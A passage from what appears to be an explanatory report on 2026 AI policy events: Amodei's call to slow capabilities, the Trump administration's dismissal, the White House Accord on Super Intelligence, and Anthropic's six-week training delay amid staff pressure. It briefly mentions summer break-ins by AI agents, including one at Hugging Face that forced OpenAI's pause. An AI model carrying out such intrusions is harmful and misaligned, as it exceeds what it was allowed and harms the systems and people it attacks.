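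Amodei has instead proposed placing outside evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company. They would have no company shares or promotion to lose, but they would know less than a good engineer about where to look for problems, so they would work best if staff could talk to them freely.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's delay

On September 12, four or five days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him within hours, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας*, which draws on The Washington Post. Amodei also wanted a narrow antitrust exemption so the companies could cooperate.

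President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day, blaming "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China pull ahead. Sacks told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down if they were frightened, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because the companies faced enormous liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. On Monday Trump posted that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

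On September 29 Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai and other executives had lunch at the White House, and companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each set up an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

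The July signers had asked for an international effort to build tools for slowing down. The accord does not include one, and the administration instead offered national, voluntary promises about safety management. The closest step to their request was a channel for handling AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed on the week before the lunch. Trump said of cooperating with China that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading".

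Staff may have influenced the accord indirectly. Coxon's post drew huge attention to the subject, Amodei's essay followed, and two days later Johnson was talking about a meeting between Trump and the heads of the labs. But Amodei had been asking for rules since June, and Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body in July. The summer's break-ins by AI agents would have put pressure on the White House in any case. Nobody involved has said that a letter or a resignation led to the lunch. At most, the sequence of events suggests that Coxon made it happen sooner.

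Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response" to the staff's concerns. But Altman said, around the time the petition appeared, that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI's pause. On August 28 OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Amodei called the delay a significant concession because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

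The announcement came after months of pressure from staff and around the time of the Axios report on their alarm, but the decision was older. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's share filing of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model from theft, a reason few of the protesting staff had emphasized. It also notes that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original or the new date. Amodei had many reasons to be cautious before and after a stock listing, and he has not said that his employees changed his mind. Hubinger and other worried staff surely argued for caution internally, as their jobs require, so some influence is likely, though there is no public evidence of it.

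The delay was also too short to show much about the power of whoever caused it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. This lends some support to Sacks, because a company can evidently withstand a short delay without its rivals' agreement. The July signers were worried about a much longer delay, which no company has tried alone.
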